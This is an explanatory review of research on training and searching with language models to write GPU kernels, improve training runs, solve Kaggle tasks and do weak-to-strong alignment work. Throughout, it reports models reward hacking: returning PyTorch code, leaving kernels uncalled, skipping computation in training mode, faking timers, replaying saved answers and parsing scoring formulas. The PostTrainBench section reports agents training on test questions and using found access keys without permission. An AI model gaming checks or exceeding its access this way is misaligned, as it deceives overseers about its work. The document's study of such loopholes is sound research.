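AutoTriton is a model with 8 billion weights that writes kernels in Triton, a Python-like language that is easier to use than NVIDIA's CUDA. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate 14,102 worked examples, then ran GRPO on 6,302 tasks, which took about 32 hours on 16 GPUs. The RL stage raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 36% on Level 1, from 27% to 45% on Level 2, and from 6% to 20% on Level 3. The share of programs that ran faster than PyTorch stayed at 10% on Level 1 but rose from 8% to 17% on Level 2.

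A model can pass every correctness test by handing back the original PyTorch code. Li and colleagues therefore added a rule that gives no reward unless the code contains "@triton.jit", the label that marks a Triton kernel. They counted the outputs without it:

| Training | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4 | 4 |
| RL without the rule | 18 | 25 |
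| RL with the rule | 5 | 6 |

The model rarely left out the label before RL (first row), so RL taught it to do so, and the rule mostly prevented that. But the count covers only what the rule checks. Li and colleagues also show outputs that contain a properly labelled kernel but never call it, so PyTorch still does all the computation. In a milder case, the model had to write a convolution followed by a step that sets negative numbers to zero. It wrote a kernel for the easy second step and left the convolution to PyTorch.

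*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such outputs are. Its verifier uses a program to check that the code calls its kernel and to look for PyTorch functions doing the main work. A large language model then judges whether the kernel performs the task. With ten attempts per problem, AutoTriton solved 87% of Level 1 and 94% of Level 2 under ordinary tests, but 57% and 1% under the verifier.

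Woo and colleagues then used the verifier in the reward for training their own model, which also had 8 billion weights. They rewarded the words of the model's plan for speed and the words of its code for correctness, so that a bug in the code did not count against a good plan. RL raised the share of verified solutions on Level 1 from 54% to 78%, and the model scored only 3 points higher when tested without the verifier. On Level 2, though, the same model solved 23% with the verifier and 77% without it. Another version, which had first imitated a different large model and trained on more varied inputs, scored 28% with the verifier and 37% without it. The examples that a model imitates before RL therefore seem to affect how much it cheats, and a stricter reward doesn't stop the cheating by itself.

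Some of this may also not be cheating. Liu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's library already has highly optimised convolutions, which small models struggle to match. An engineer who wanted a faster network might sensibly keep the library's convolution and fuse the operations around it. The verifier enforces the narrower goal of having the model write the kernels itself. This requires an AI judge, so the reward is no longer automatic.

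Liu and colleagues used an automatic check that records which Triton kernels run. One of their model's tricks was to write code that detected PyTorch's training mode and skipped the real computation. Their environment, KernelGym, runs each program in both training and evaluation mode and rejects code that launches no Triton kernel. The model stopped improving after about 50 training steps when this check was left out. In the run that included it, the share of hacked outputs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%. However, the check doesn't test whether a kernel does anything important, so it would accept the program that uses PyTorch for its convolution.

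### Kernels that are correct and hardly faster

Once most of the fake kernels were gone, Liu and colleagues ran into a second problem, which they call lazy optimization. The share of Level 2 programs with any speedup kept rising during training, but the share with a speedup of at least 1.2x levelled off after about 100 steps. In one example, the model wrote a real, correct kernel for a small summation and left the rest to PyTorch. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so making it faster could not noticeably speed up the program.

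They tested two explanations for the plateau. The first was unstable training, because the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities. Discarding rollouts where these probabilities differed too much made training much smoother but did not raise the plateau. The second was the reward, which was high even for a correct kernel that changed nothing. So they added to the reward the share of GPU time that the program spends in the model's own kernels. In a well-fused example this share was 86%, which would raise the reward of the 8-millisecond program from 2.5 to 3.36. They also discarded every rollout with a share below 30% and kept only some of those between 30% and 40%. These two changes raised the plateau.

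The new term is also an imperfect proxy. A program that takes twice as long as PyTorch but spends 90% of its time in the model's kernels gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, more than the 2.0 for a lazy program that runs at PyTorch's speed. Liu and colleagues argue that the speed term dominates because the share can never exceed 1, and they report no sign of their model exploiting this flaw.

Their 8-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels. It then sped up 5.6% of Level 2 programs by a factor of at least 1.2, and RL raised that share to 20.0%. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 25.6%, close to GPT-5's 28.6%. These speedups are relative to PyTorch's ordinary mode. Against torch.compile, which already fuses some operations, the larger model reached 1.9% and GPT-5 reached 3.6%.

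The result has been only partly reproduced. In *daVinci-kernel*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran the larger model and got 18.1%, compared with the 25.6% Liu and colleagues had published, although it found at least some speedup on more programs than before. Their system uses the same reward and adds a library of written optimisation tips, which the model consults and extends during training. Without the library, their smaller model sped up 51.6% of Level 2 programs but doubled the speed of only 2.1%. With it, the model sped up fewer programs (44.8%) but doubled the speed of more (7.9%). RL on this reward seems to be good at finding small speedups but poor at finding large ones.

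### A much larger training run

Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, got far better results by starting from a model with 230 billion weights. They had a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations into each new task, then filtered out tasks that were random, trivial or too similar to KernelBench, leaving 6,000 tasks. In each rollout, the model being trained could take up to 150 turns to write, compile, time and revise its CUDA code.

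The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. The researchers traced this to the rarity of CUDA, which makes up less than 0.01% of models' training text. The model assigned tiny probabilities to many of the words it needed, so small rounding differences caused wild swings in the weight updates. The researchers fixed this by adding three preparatory stages: simpler RL in which the model writes each kernel in one go, training the model to imitate its own successful rollouts, and separately training the second network that estimates rewards. The main run then lasted 150 steps.

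The training setup also included safeguards for the reward. File permissions stopped the model from editing the test scripts, the environment blocked calls to PyTorch's own versions of the operations, and the model had no web access. A separate pool of 128 GPUs checked and timed the kernels so that other jobs would not disturb the measurements.

The trained model wrote correct kernels that ran faster than torch.compile's on 96.8% of KernelBench problems, compared with 27.2% for the same model before training and 66.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. This is the strongest evidence that RL can teach kernel writing, because the model had the same tools and problems before and after training. The comparison counts the best kernel from each rollout, so the results reflect some search as well as what the model learned.

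### Whether the stopwatch can be trusted

In July 2026, a year after AutoTriton, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported further faults in KernelBench. The benchmark's PyTorch baseline leaves a standard hardware feature for fast matrix multiplication switched off. One line of code turns it on, so a kernel can appear much faster just by using it. The test inputs were also all positive numbers. GPT-5.5 exploited this on ReLU, the operation that sets negative numbers to zero, by returning the input unchanged, and scored a speedup of 374x.

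When the feature was switched on and the hidden tests included negative, very small and larger numbers, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 still averaged 1.63 on Level 2 in a lower-precision format where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, so some of its skill was real. Zhang and colleagues tested models that wrote each kernel without feedback and did not retest the model that Dai and colleagues trained. That model's training and evaluation followed KernelBench's usual rules for test inputs, so the same weakness may have inflated its results.

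Agents that can run code find more elaborate tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate at lower precision and convert the answer back, which 259 submissions did. Another 134 replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times, and 67 saved the right answers during the correctness check and replayed them during timing. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reported speedups above 1,000x after storing outputs in a similar way, until people added explicit rules against it.

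Designers can treat implausible speedups as failures. *MusaCoder* (2026) does this in its reward for kernels that run on chips from the Chinese company Moore Threads, but such a rule could also reject a real speedup. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model to users, then measures the response time and the model's accuracy. These measurements are closer to what a company wants, but taking them would make every rollout slower.

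Even in kernel optimization, the most measurable kind of AI research, it took a great deal of engineering to make the reward roughly measure what it was supposed to. Researchers found most of the loopholes only after a model had exploited them and someone had read the code. This is tolerable in kernel work because an expert can see that a function returns its input, and a wrong reward wastes only some computing time.

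### How far the skill reaches

The models in these RL studies learned a narrow part of research. Someone else had already chosen the operation, written a correct version and fixed the input sizes, so the model didn't have to decide which part of a system was worth speeding up. The studies measure success on kernel benchmarks, so they provide no evidence that the training helps with other research. Even in kernel writing, performance depends partly on information outside the model's weights. When Fu and colleagues removed the library of tips from their trained 8-billion-parameter model, the share of Level 2 programs it sped up at all fell from 44.8% to 20.6%.

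General-purpose models have also become strong at writing fast kernels through search, with their weights fixed. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a target speed, a few constraints and access to NVIDIA's B200 chips, with no kernel-specific tools or advice. Its kernels beat the best human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10 operations, with average speedups of 1.14x to 2.34x. In one session, the model worked alone for 8.9 hours, switched programming languages when it judged that the first had reached its limit, and cut the running time from 302 to about 96 microseconds, compared with 125 for the kernel it had to beat. The experiment can't show how much of this ability came from training on kernel tasks.

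Each of those kernels handled a single input size. On 12 test cases from four operations, Fable 5.1's kernels averaged 1.18 times the speed of the reference kernels when each case had its own session. When one session had to produce code for every input size in an operation's definition, the average fell to 0.71 times.

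## Experiments training models to improve training runs and benchmark scores

A kernel writer can check a new version against a known correct output and time it in seconds, but someone improving a training run has to decide what to change and then train a model to find out whether the change helped. Si and colleagues built their two environments to test whether language models can learn this kind of work from the results of their own experiments. They insisted on experiments because, in their earlier studies, research ideas from language models often looked convincing to expert reviewers but turned out to be ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

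The pre-training environment comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The model has 124 million weights and is trained on web text using eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The time taken to reach that loss would be an awkward reward, because a run with a bad idea may get there hours late or never, so Si and colleagues gave every proposal the same 25 minutes and rewarded the reciprocal of the loss. The starting code reaches a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307.

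The task in the post-training environment is to improve GRPO. The starting code uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward is the highest accuracy that model reaches on a validation set within a fixed time, which is 48.0% with the starting code.

### From an idea to a score

The model under training writes an idea in plain English with a short description of the code changes. A second language model turns the idea into code. It writes ten versions in parallel, tries up to twice to repair any that don't fit the existing files, and submits the first one that fits. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker program runs the experiment. Only the first model is trained on the result. If the experiment crashes, the idea gets a reward of 0.

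The reward therefore depends on the coding model as well as the idea, and a good idea can receive no reward because another model's code has a bug. In the post-training environment, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it implemented them itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas.

The leaks of future text came from proposals that changed the attention mechanism, the part of the network that lets each word use information from other words. Si and colleagues responded by freezing all the evaluation settings and writing an evaluation in which the network makes one prediction at a time, without access to later text. In the post-training environment, they put the validation code in a separate file that the coding model can't read or change.

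### Search compared with people

The model's weights stayed fixed during the search, which started with a batch of new ideas, 50 for post-training and 80 for pre-training. In each later round, the model combined earlier successes into variants and also wrote ideas that had to differ from earlier ones. The share of variants grew over time.

| Task | Starting code | Best result of the search | Best human result |
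|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: minutes to reach the target loss | 35.9 | 19.7 | about 2.1 |

The human result in post-training comes from a Stanford course on language models, which set the same problem as an assignment. The search beat the best student by 0.6 points, a small margin, especially since it picked its winner from 500 ideas by the same validation score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning recipe in the second round, and further rounds did not improve on it. The recipe removed two of GRPO's standard corrections, one of which limits how far a batch can move the weights, and carefully tuned the remaining settings.

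On the pre-training task, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving its recipe for most of the ten rounds. The final recipe combined architectural changes, tuned settings and averaging of the weights saved during training, but it was still more than nine times slower than the speedrun record of December 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the record-holders had been building on one another's code for a year and a half.

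Some of the ideas closely resembled ones in papers from the previous three months. For example, Sonnet proposed a bonus for answers that differ from the others in their group. A reviewer might well have approved of this idea, but it scored 19.2%, far below the starting code.

### Why the average rose and the best idea did not

For the RL experiment, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, using GRPO with groups of 256 ideas in the post-training environment and 128 in the pre-training environment. Average accuracy in the post-training environment rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 steps, and average reward in the pre-training environment rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps. The best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear trend.

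Both final averages are lower than the untouched starting code's score because they count failed experiments as zero. The gain in pre-training could come entirely from fewer failures. If every experiment that ran merely matched the starting code, increasing the share that ran from 63% to 80% would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

The reward is only slightly higher for a better idea than for one that merely matches the starting code. Turning a crash into a working copy of the starting code raises the reward by 0.307. The best recipe from the search has a loss of 3.1407 and earns 0.318, so discovering it adds only another 0.011. GRPO's rescaling doesn't help much. If 60% of the ideas in a group match the starting code and the rest fail, each failure gets an advantage of about −1.22 and each working idea about +0.82. An idea as good as the best recipe would get about +0.89, so training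 would reinforce it only slightly more than an idea that matched the starting code.

Ambitious ideas also fail more often. For example, a simple change might run 95% of the time and match the starting code, while a complicated one runs 30% of the time and matches the best recipe when it does. The average reward is 0.29 for the simple change and 0.10 for the complicated one, so RL will favour the simple change unless the complicated one runs at least 92% of the time. A search, however, needs only one success, and five tries at the complicated change have an 83% chance of producing one.

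The training records fit this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran less often, and the model's reasoning became shorter as training went on, whereas the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models grew longer during RL. In pre-training, the model settled on two simple ideas. One replaced a standard method of rescaling the network's internal values with a different method, and the other averaged the weights saved during training. Together they made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 in the last.

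A better reward scale would probably reduce this collapse but not eliminate it. If one idea earns 0.30 on average and another earns 0.29, a model maximises its average reward by always proposing the first, although any researcher would want to try both. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of how training on a single score, including with GRPO, reduces the variety of a model's solutions. It also warns that the usual remedy, a bonus for randomness, preserves useless variety as well as useful variety. *REI* (2026) reports a similar collapse among ideas for recommender systems. Changing the loss function improves the test score quickly, so RL favours it over ideas such as modelling a user's separate interests, which may help only after further work.

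Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the post-training environment:

- They added earlier ideas and their results to the prompt, which made no clear difference.
- They rewarded longer outputs, which stopped the reasoning from shrinking but didn't raise the total reward.
- They penalised ideas that resembled those of the previous batch. This kept the ideas varied, but accuracy rose no faster than in the main run.

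They stopped all three runs early, so a longer run or a different penalty might still work.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the learning objective and how much from the coding model. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave this result to language models and asked what to work on next. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed fixing the objective, while GPT-OSS 120B suggested a coding model that could implement complicated ideas. Both would probably help. A reliable coding model would remove most of the penalty for ambitious ideas, but the objective would still not reward a second good idea.

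### What one batch costs

A batch in the pre-training environment contains 128 ideas, each of which needs eight GPUs for 25 minutes. If every idea runs to the end, a batch takes 128 × 8 × 25/60, or about 427 GPU-hours, compared with about 512 for the whole RL stage of the kernel-writing model AutoTriton. At 427 GPU-hours per batch, the 68 batches take about 29,000 GPU-hours, while the search tested 800 ideas in at most 2,700. These figures exclude the compute used by the language models that wrote the ideas and the code.

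Larger groups would make RL more likely to sample a rare success, but here each extra idea requires more than three GPU-hours. Researchers who want to train models on machine learning work have therefore mostly turned to smaller problems.

### Kaggle competitions as training tasks

Kaggle is a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset, such as identifying a plant from measurements of its leaves. MLE-Bench turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents. For each task, the agent writes a program that trains a predictor, and a grader compares the predictions with the hidden answers. Some of these programs finish in seconds.

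Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on 12 of these competitions. They chose competitions where the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, because RL needs some valid solutions to learn from. They trained a separate copy for each competition, which took one to three days on eight GPUs, or roughly 200 to 600 GPU-hours.

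They compared the best of 128 solutions from each trained copy with the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which searched for solutions for 24 or 100 hours with fixed weights. They count 8 wins for the small model, but it beat all three on only 7 tasks according to their published scores. Its error on leaf classification was 0.124, against 0.436 for Claude. On matching phrases from patents, it scored 0.527 and Claude scored 0.805.

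This is good evidence that RL can turn a weak model into a specialist. It doesn't show that the model became a better machine learning engineer in general, because each copy was trained and tested on the same competition. The reward also came from the same grader that produced the final scores, so the experiment had no held-out test.

A program that fails to load the data and one that fails while saving its answers would normally get the same reward. To distinguish them, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang had another copy of the model insert lines that print messages such as "loaded data" when the program reaches certain stages. A complete failure gets −10 and each message adds 0.1, while a valid solution gets its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. The copy that inserts the messages is not trained. If the agent inserted them itself, it could increase its reward by printing the messages without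 completing the stages.

They added the messages partly because the agent had found a loophole when the test score was the only reward. In one competition, the agent had to pick out the words that made a tweet sound positive or negative. It learned to write out the scoring formula and use it to search the test tweets for a likely phrase, without using any machine learning.

### Putting a price on time

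On a text-classification task, the agent came to write programs that ran in under a second, even though slower ones scored better and the reward did not depend on speed. This happened because the training system updated the agent's weights as soon as results arrived. If a model is equally likely to write a 10-second program and a 100-second one, the machines return ten results from the fast kind for each result from the slow kind, so the fast kind has ten times the influence on the weights. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. The agent then found slower methods that scored better, though its programs still tended to get faster during training.

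Speed does matter in research, because an hour spent on one experiment isn't available for another. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, make the trade-off explicit by training on

r − ρδ

Here r is the score, δ is the running time, and ρ is an estimate of how much reward a good policy earns per unit of time. The product ρδ estimates the reward the agent could have earned by spending that time on something else. Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 10 seconds and another scores 0.85 in 60 seconds. If ρ is 0.01 per second, they are worth 0.70 and 0.25 after subtracting ρδ, so the faster program is better. If ρ is 0.0005 per second, they are worth 0.795 and 0.82, so the slower program is better. Tian and Yang update ρ during training from the agent's past attempts, since nobody knows the right value in advance.

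Penalizing programs for the time they use creates a new way to cheat. A program that crashes on its first line scores 0 and incurs almost no time penalty, so it can end up with a higher total than an honest attempt that scores below zero. Tian and Yang therefore give every failure the penalty for using the full time limit and subtract another 10 points.

The experiments used a model with 4 billion weights. On 22 MLE-Bench tasks, the method scored an average of 19.2% better than ordinary RL with the same time budget, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In a contest to identify who wrote horror stories, ordinary RL produced a program that trained for 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the new method produced a simpler program that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. These results are averages over many attempts, so they don't show whether the best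 attempt improved, which was the weak point in Si and colleagues' experiment.

Tian and Yang also used the nanoGPT speedrun, where they report that their method beat the target loss of 3.28 by a margin 85.7% larger than ordinary RL's. The figure compares losses, not training speed. If ordinary RL had reached a loss of 3.270, for example, their method would have reached about 3.261. A separate frontier model wrote the code for each proposal, so the small model only had to decide what to change. One of its successful proposals was a faster kernel for part of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

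### Predicting results instead of running experiments

Another way to save time is to run fewer experiments. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, had a language model read each program and predict its score. A GPU can process many such predictions together, whereas each real experiment needs its own machine time. The researchers still ran the real experiments for about 10% of the groups and used those results to correct the predictions.

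The correction matters because consistent errors in a reward do more harm than random ones. For example, if the predictor overrates complicated programs, more training won't remove the error. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues prove this for their setting, and in their experiments, correcting consistent errors improved the results more than reducing random errors did.

| Training of the 9-billion-weight model | GPU-hours | Average percentile on held-out Kaggle tasks |
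|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 |
| RL with real experiments | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| RL with predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| RL with predictions and corrections | 349 | 21.6 |

The percentile ranks each solution against those of the people who entered the competition, so the best agent still did worse than most entrants. But none of the test tasks appeared in training, which makes the result much better evidence of a general skill than training on one competition at a time. On a second benchmark, the fully corrected method also raised the same model's score from 23.9 to 32.8.

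Predictions should work best when the outcome is fairly obvious from the code. They seem less promising for the most important discoveries, since an idea that surprises experts would probably surprise the predictor too. The method partly compensates by giving real experiments more weight when predictions are wrong. But it runs real experiments for only about 10% of the groups, so the model would then be learning mostly from a small number of results.

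Other papers have made the experiments smaller. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) generates miniature tasks that run quickly enough for ordinary GRPO. *AceGRPO* (2026) trains for 400 steps, with only 64 rollouts per step, on the 134 real competitions left after removing 68 that overlap with MLE-Bench.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is closer to the work of an AI company than Kaggle tasks, which mostly involve small predictive models. An agent gets a language model that has finished pre-training, one H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. The full test combines four models with seven benchmarks. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading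 the developer's finished model, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission.

Scores have risen since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a score of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four models, SmolLM3-3B, whose official version scores 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored higher than the official one on calling software functions correctly, which a program can check (93.5% against 84.0%). It scored much lower on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended answers (13.6% against 49.2%). The comparison favours the agent, because it can train a different version for each benchmark, while the official model has to do well on all of them.

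These agents search with fixed weights. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to train the skill into a model. They had agents turn datasets from research papers and an existing evaluation platform into 281 environments, where the task in each is to improve the score on one dataset. They kept a dataset only if a stronger model beat a weaker one by at least ten points, and dropped those where both scored very high or very low. About 41 of the environments use safety datasets, so the same process can produce tasks for raising safety scores as well as mathematics scores.

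Gao and colleagues let frontier models work on the tasks for up to five hours each, kept 324 successful sessions, and trained smaller models to imitate them. One likely reason they didn't use RL is the amount of compute it would take. With one GPU per rollout, a group of 128 five-hour rollouts would take 640 GPU-hours, 1.5 times as many as a batch in Si and colleagues' pre-training environment.

Imitation training raised the PostTrainBench score of a model with 35 billion weights from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 scored under the same conditions. Much of the gain came from basic competence. Before imitation training, the model completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 settings, and afterwards it did so in all 28. Many early improvements came from getting the output format right and ensuring that the trained model stopped writing at the right point.

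Gao and colleagues also compared ways of choosing sessions for the model to imitate. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 26.1 when trained on every session that improved the result, and 30.7 when trained only on sessions free of bad habits, such as changing the recipe repeatedly without looking at any mistakes. With both filters, it scored 53.3. The shorter version has only 12 settings, so the exact numbers may not mean much, but they suggest that in RL, a reward for the final score alone would reinforce some poor research practice. Filtering also left few sessions on the hardest mathematics tasks, because those sessions rarely improved the result, and the model stayed weak at competition mathematics.

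### The speedrun in late 2026

Agents have come much closer to the best human results on the speedrun since the experiments of Si and colleagues, though on a narrower version of the contest. This version, the optimizer track, counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting weights and some settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, which took about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

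Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models on the same track. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. This closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, which implies a record of about 2,600 steps, so people had apparently moved ahead again. All of these agents worked with fixed weights, so the results show how useful the score is for search, but little about what a model would learn from RL on it.

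In the main contest, most records since January 2025 have cut the time by less than 2%. Rewarding changes this small requires very precise timing, or luck will determine which ones win. In October 2026, Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* reported a drop from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. He used the computer's idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow a given phrase in 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

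The table helps most with text that repeats. For instance, the validation set contains passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that also occur a few times in the table's source text. On a selection of such passages, a model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while Brunborg's model has a loss between 0.03 and 0.19. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

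By the contest's measure, this is a larger advance than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. Its value for large models is much harder to judge, because they train on far more text and have more room to memorise common phrases. Neither a 25-minute experiment on a model with 124 million weights nor one that takes 6.7 seconds can show how much it would help large models.

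## Experiments on weak-to-strong supervision with an automatic score

Alignment research has few established measurements comparable to kernel speed or validation loss. Weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well using only labels from a weaker model, is an exception because a program can score any proposed solution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on this problem and scored far higher than two human researchers.

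### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the problem of weak-to-strong supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Developers align current models largely with human ratings, which work as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. But a model much more capable than people might write a million lines of complicated code, and no rater could tell whether it was safe to run. Nobody can experiment on such a model yet, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the more capable system.

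The larger model, called the student, could learn to copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better than the teacher because a strong model has already learned a lot in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also judge to some extent whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task to perform, and the student can use what it learned in pretraining to answer correctly in some cases where the labels are wrong.

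They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the accuracy of the weak model, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on the true labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% has recovered 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97. If the student does worse than the weak model, the PGR is negative.

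PGR measures the share of the gap that the student recovers, so a high value doesn't mean the student is good at the task. In this example, the student with a PGR of 0.97 still gets a fifth of the questions wrong. Measurement error also matters more when the gap is small. An error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when it is 5 points.

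When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much smaller model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the smaller model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels on standard language tasks. That rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for favoring its own confident predictions. The stronger model usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

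### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account of Anthropic's experiment. It used two small open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion weights) as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion) as the student. Training the student takes less than two hours. Every question in the three datasets has two possible answers. The chat questions ask which of two replies is better, the maths questions ask whether a solution is correct, and the coding questions ask whether a program is correct.

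To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data. Their best PGR was 0.23.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, the code for the published methods, and access to a shared forum and code store. The true labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted its predictions. After five more days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. They worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000 for computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

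The comparison with the human researchers is rough. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "bounded human comparison", and the blog post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. That may be true, but few teams could run that many experiments in five days, and few would want to spend 800 hours of researchers' time on improving one score.

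Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Looks inside the student for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones, then adjusts its weights until its verdicts are confident and don't depend on the order of the answers | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects for it | 0.78 |
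| Overlap Density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels fit best with how the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL Curriculum | Trains first on the half of the examples that the teacher is most sure about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Gives less definite labels to the examples that the student learns least from | 0.62 |

EM Posterior shows how a student can do better than its labels. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A on a type of question it gets right 70% of the time, while the student, before training, gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines these estimates into odds of (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8), or about 0.58 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 37%. The student then trains on that probability instead of the teacher's answer. The method repeats the calculation twice, using the partly trained student's estimates in place of its original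 ones.

The authors had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They could still understand the resulting methods, and checking one took them much less time than inventing it would have. They also looked for signs that the agents were raising the score by adding more and more tricks. The methods became more complicated early on, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same.

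### Different starting points

Each of the nine agents began with a different research direction. The researchers described these directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). One direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with ways of getting answers from a model without labels. Another was to use interpretability tools, and a third was to give some training examples more weight than others.

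Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress and finished with a PGR somewhat under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline.

Si and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained a model with RL to propose research ideas, and the reward seemed to explain much of it. Here the agents' weights never changed, so training on the score can't have caused the narrowing. More likely, nine copies of one model reading the same forum tend to reach the same conclusions about what to try.

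It isn't clear how general the benefit of assigned directions is, because the comparison involved only one team of each kind. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of ten other alignment problems, found no gain from starting agents on ideas written by human researchers.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could organise their own work. The fixed sequence led them to run full-scale experiments on untested assumptions, whereas agents with more freedom first ran a small test of the assumption. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded principled turned out to be useless.

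### Maths, coding and a production model

The score of 0.97 came from the dataset the agents had worked on for five days. To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the maths and coding data. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other method reached 0.75 on maths, but on coding it left the student worse than its teacher. This method depended heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

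The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released, using the company's own training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method in their technical account as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The researchers therefore seem never to have tested the top-scoring method at that scale.

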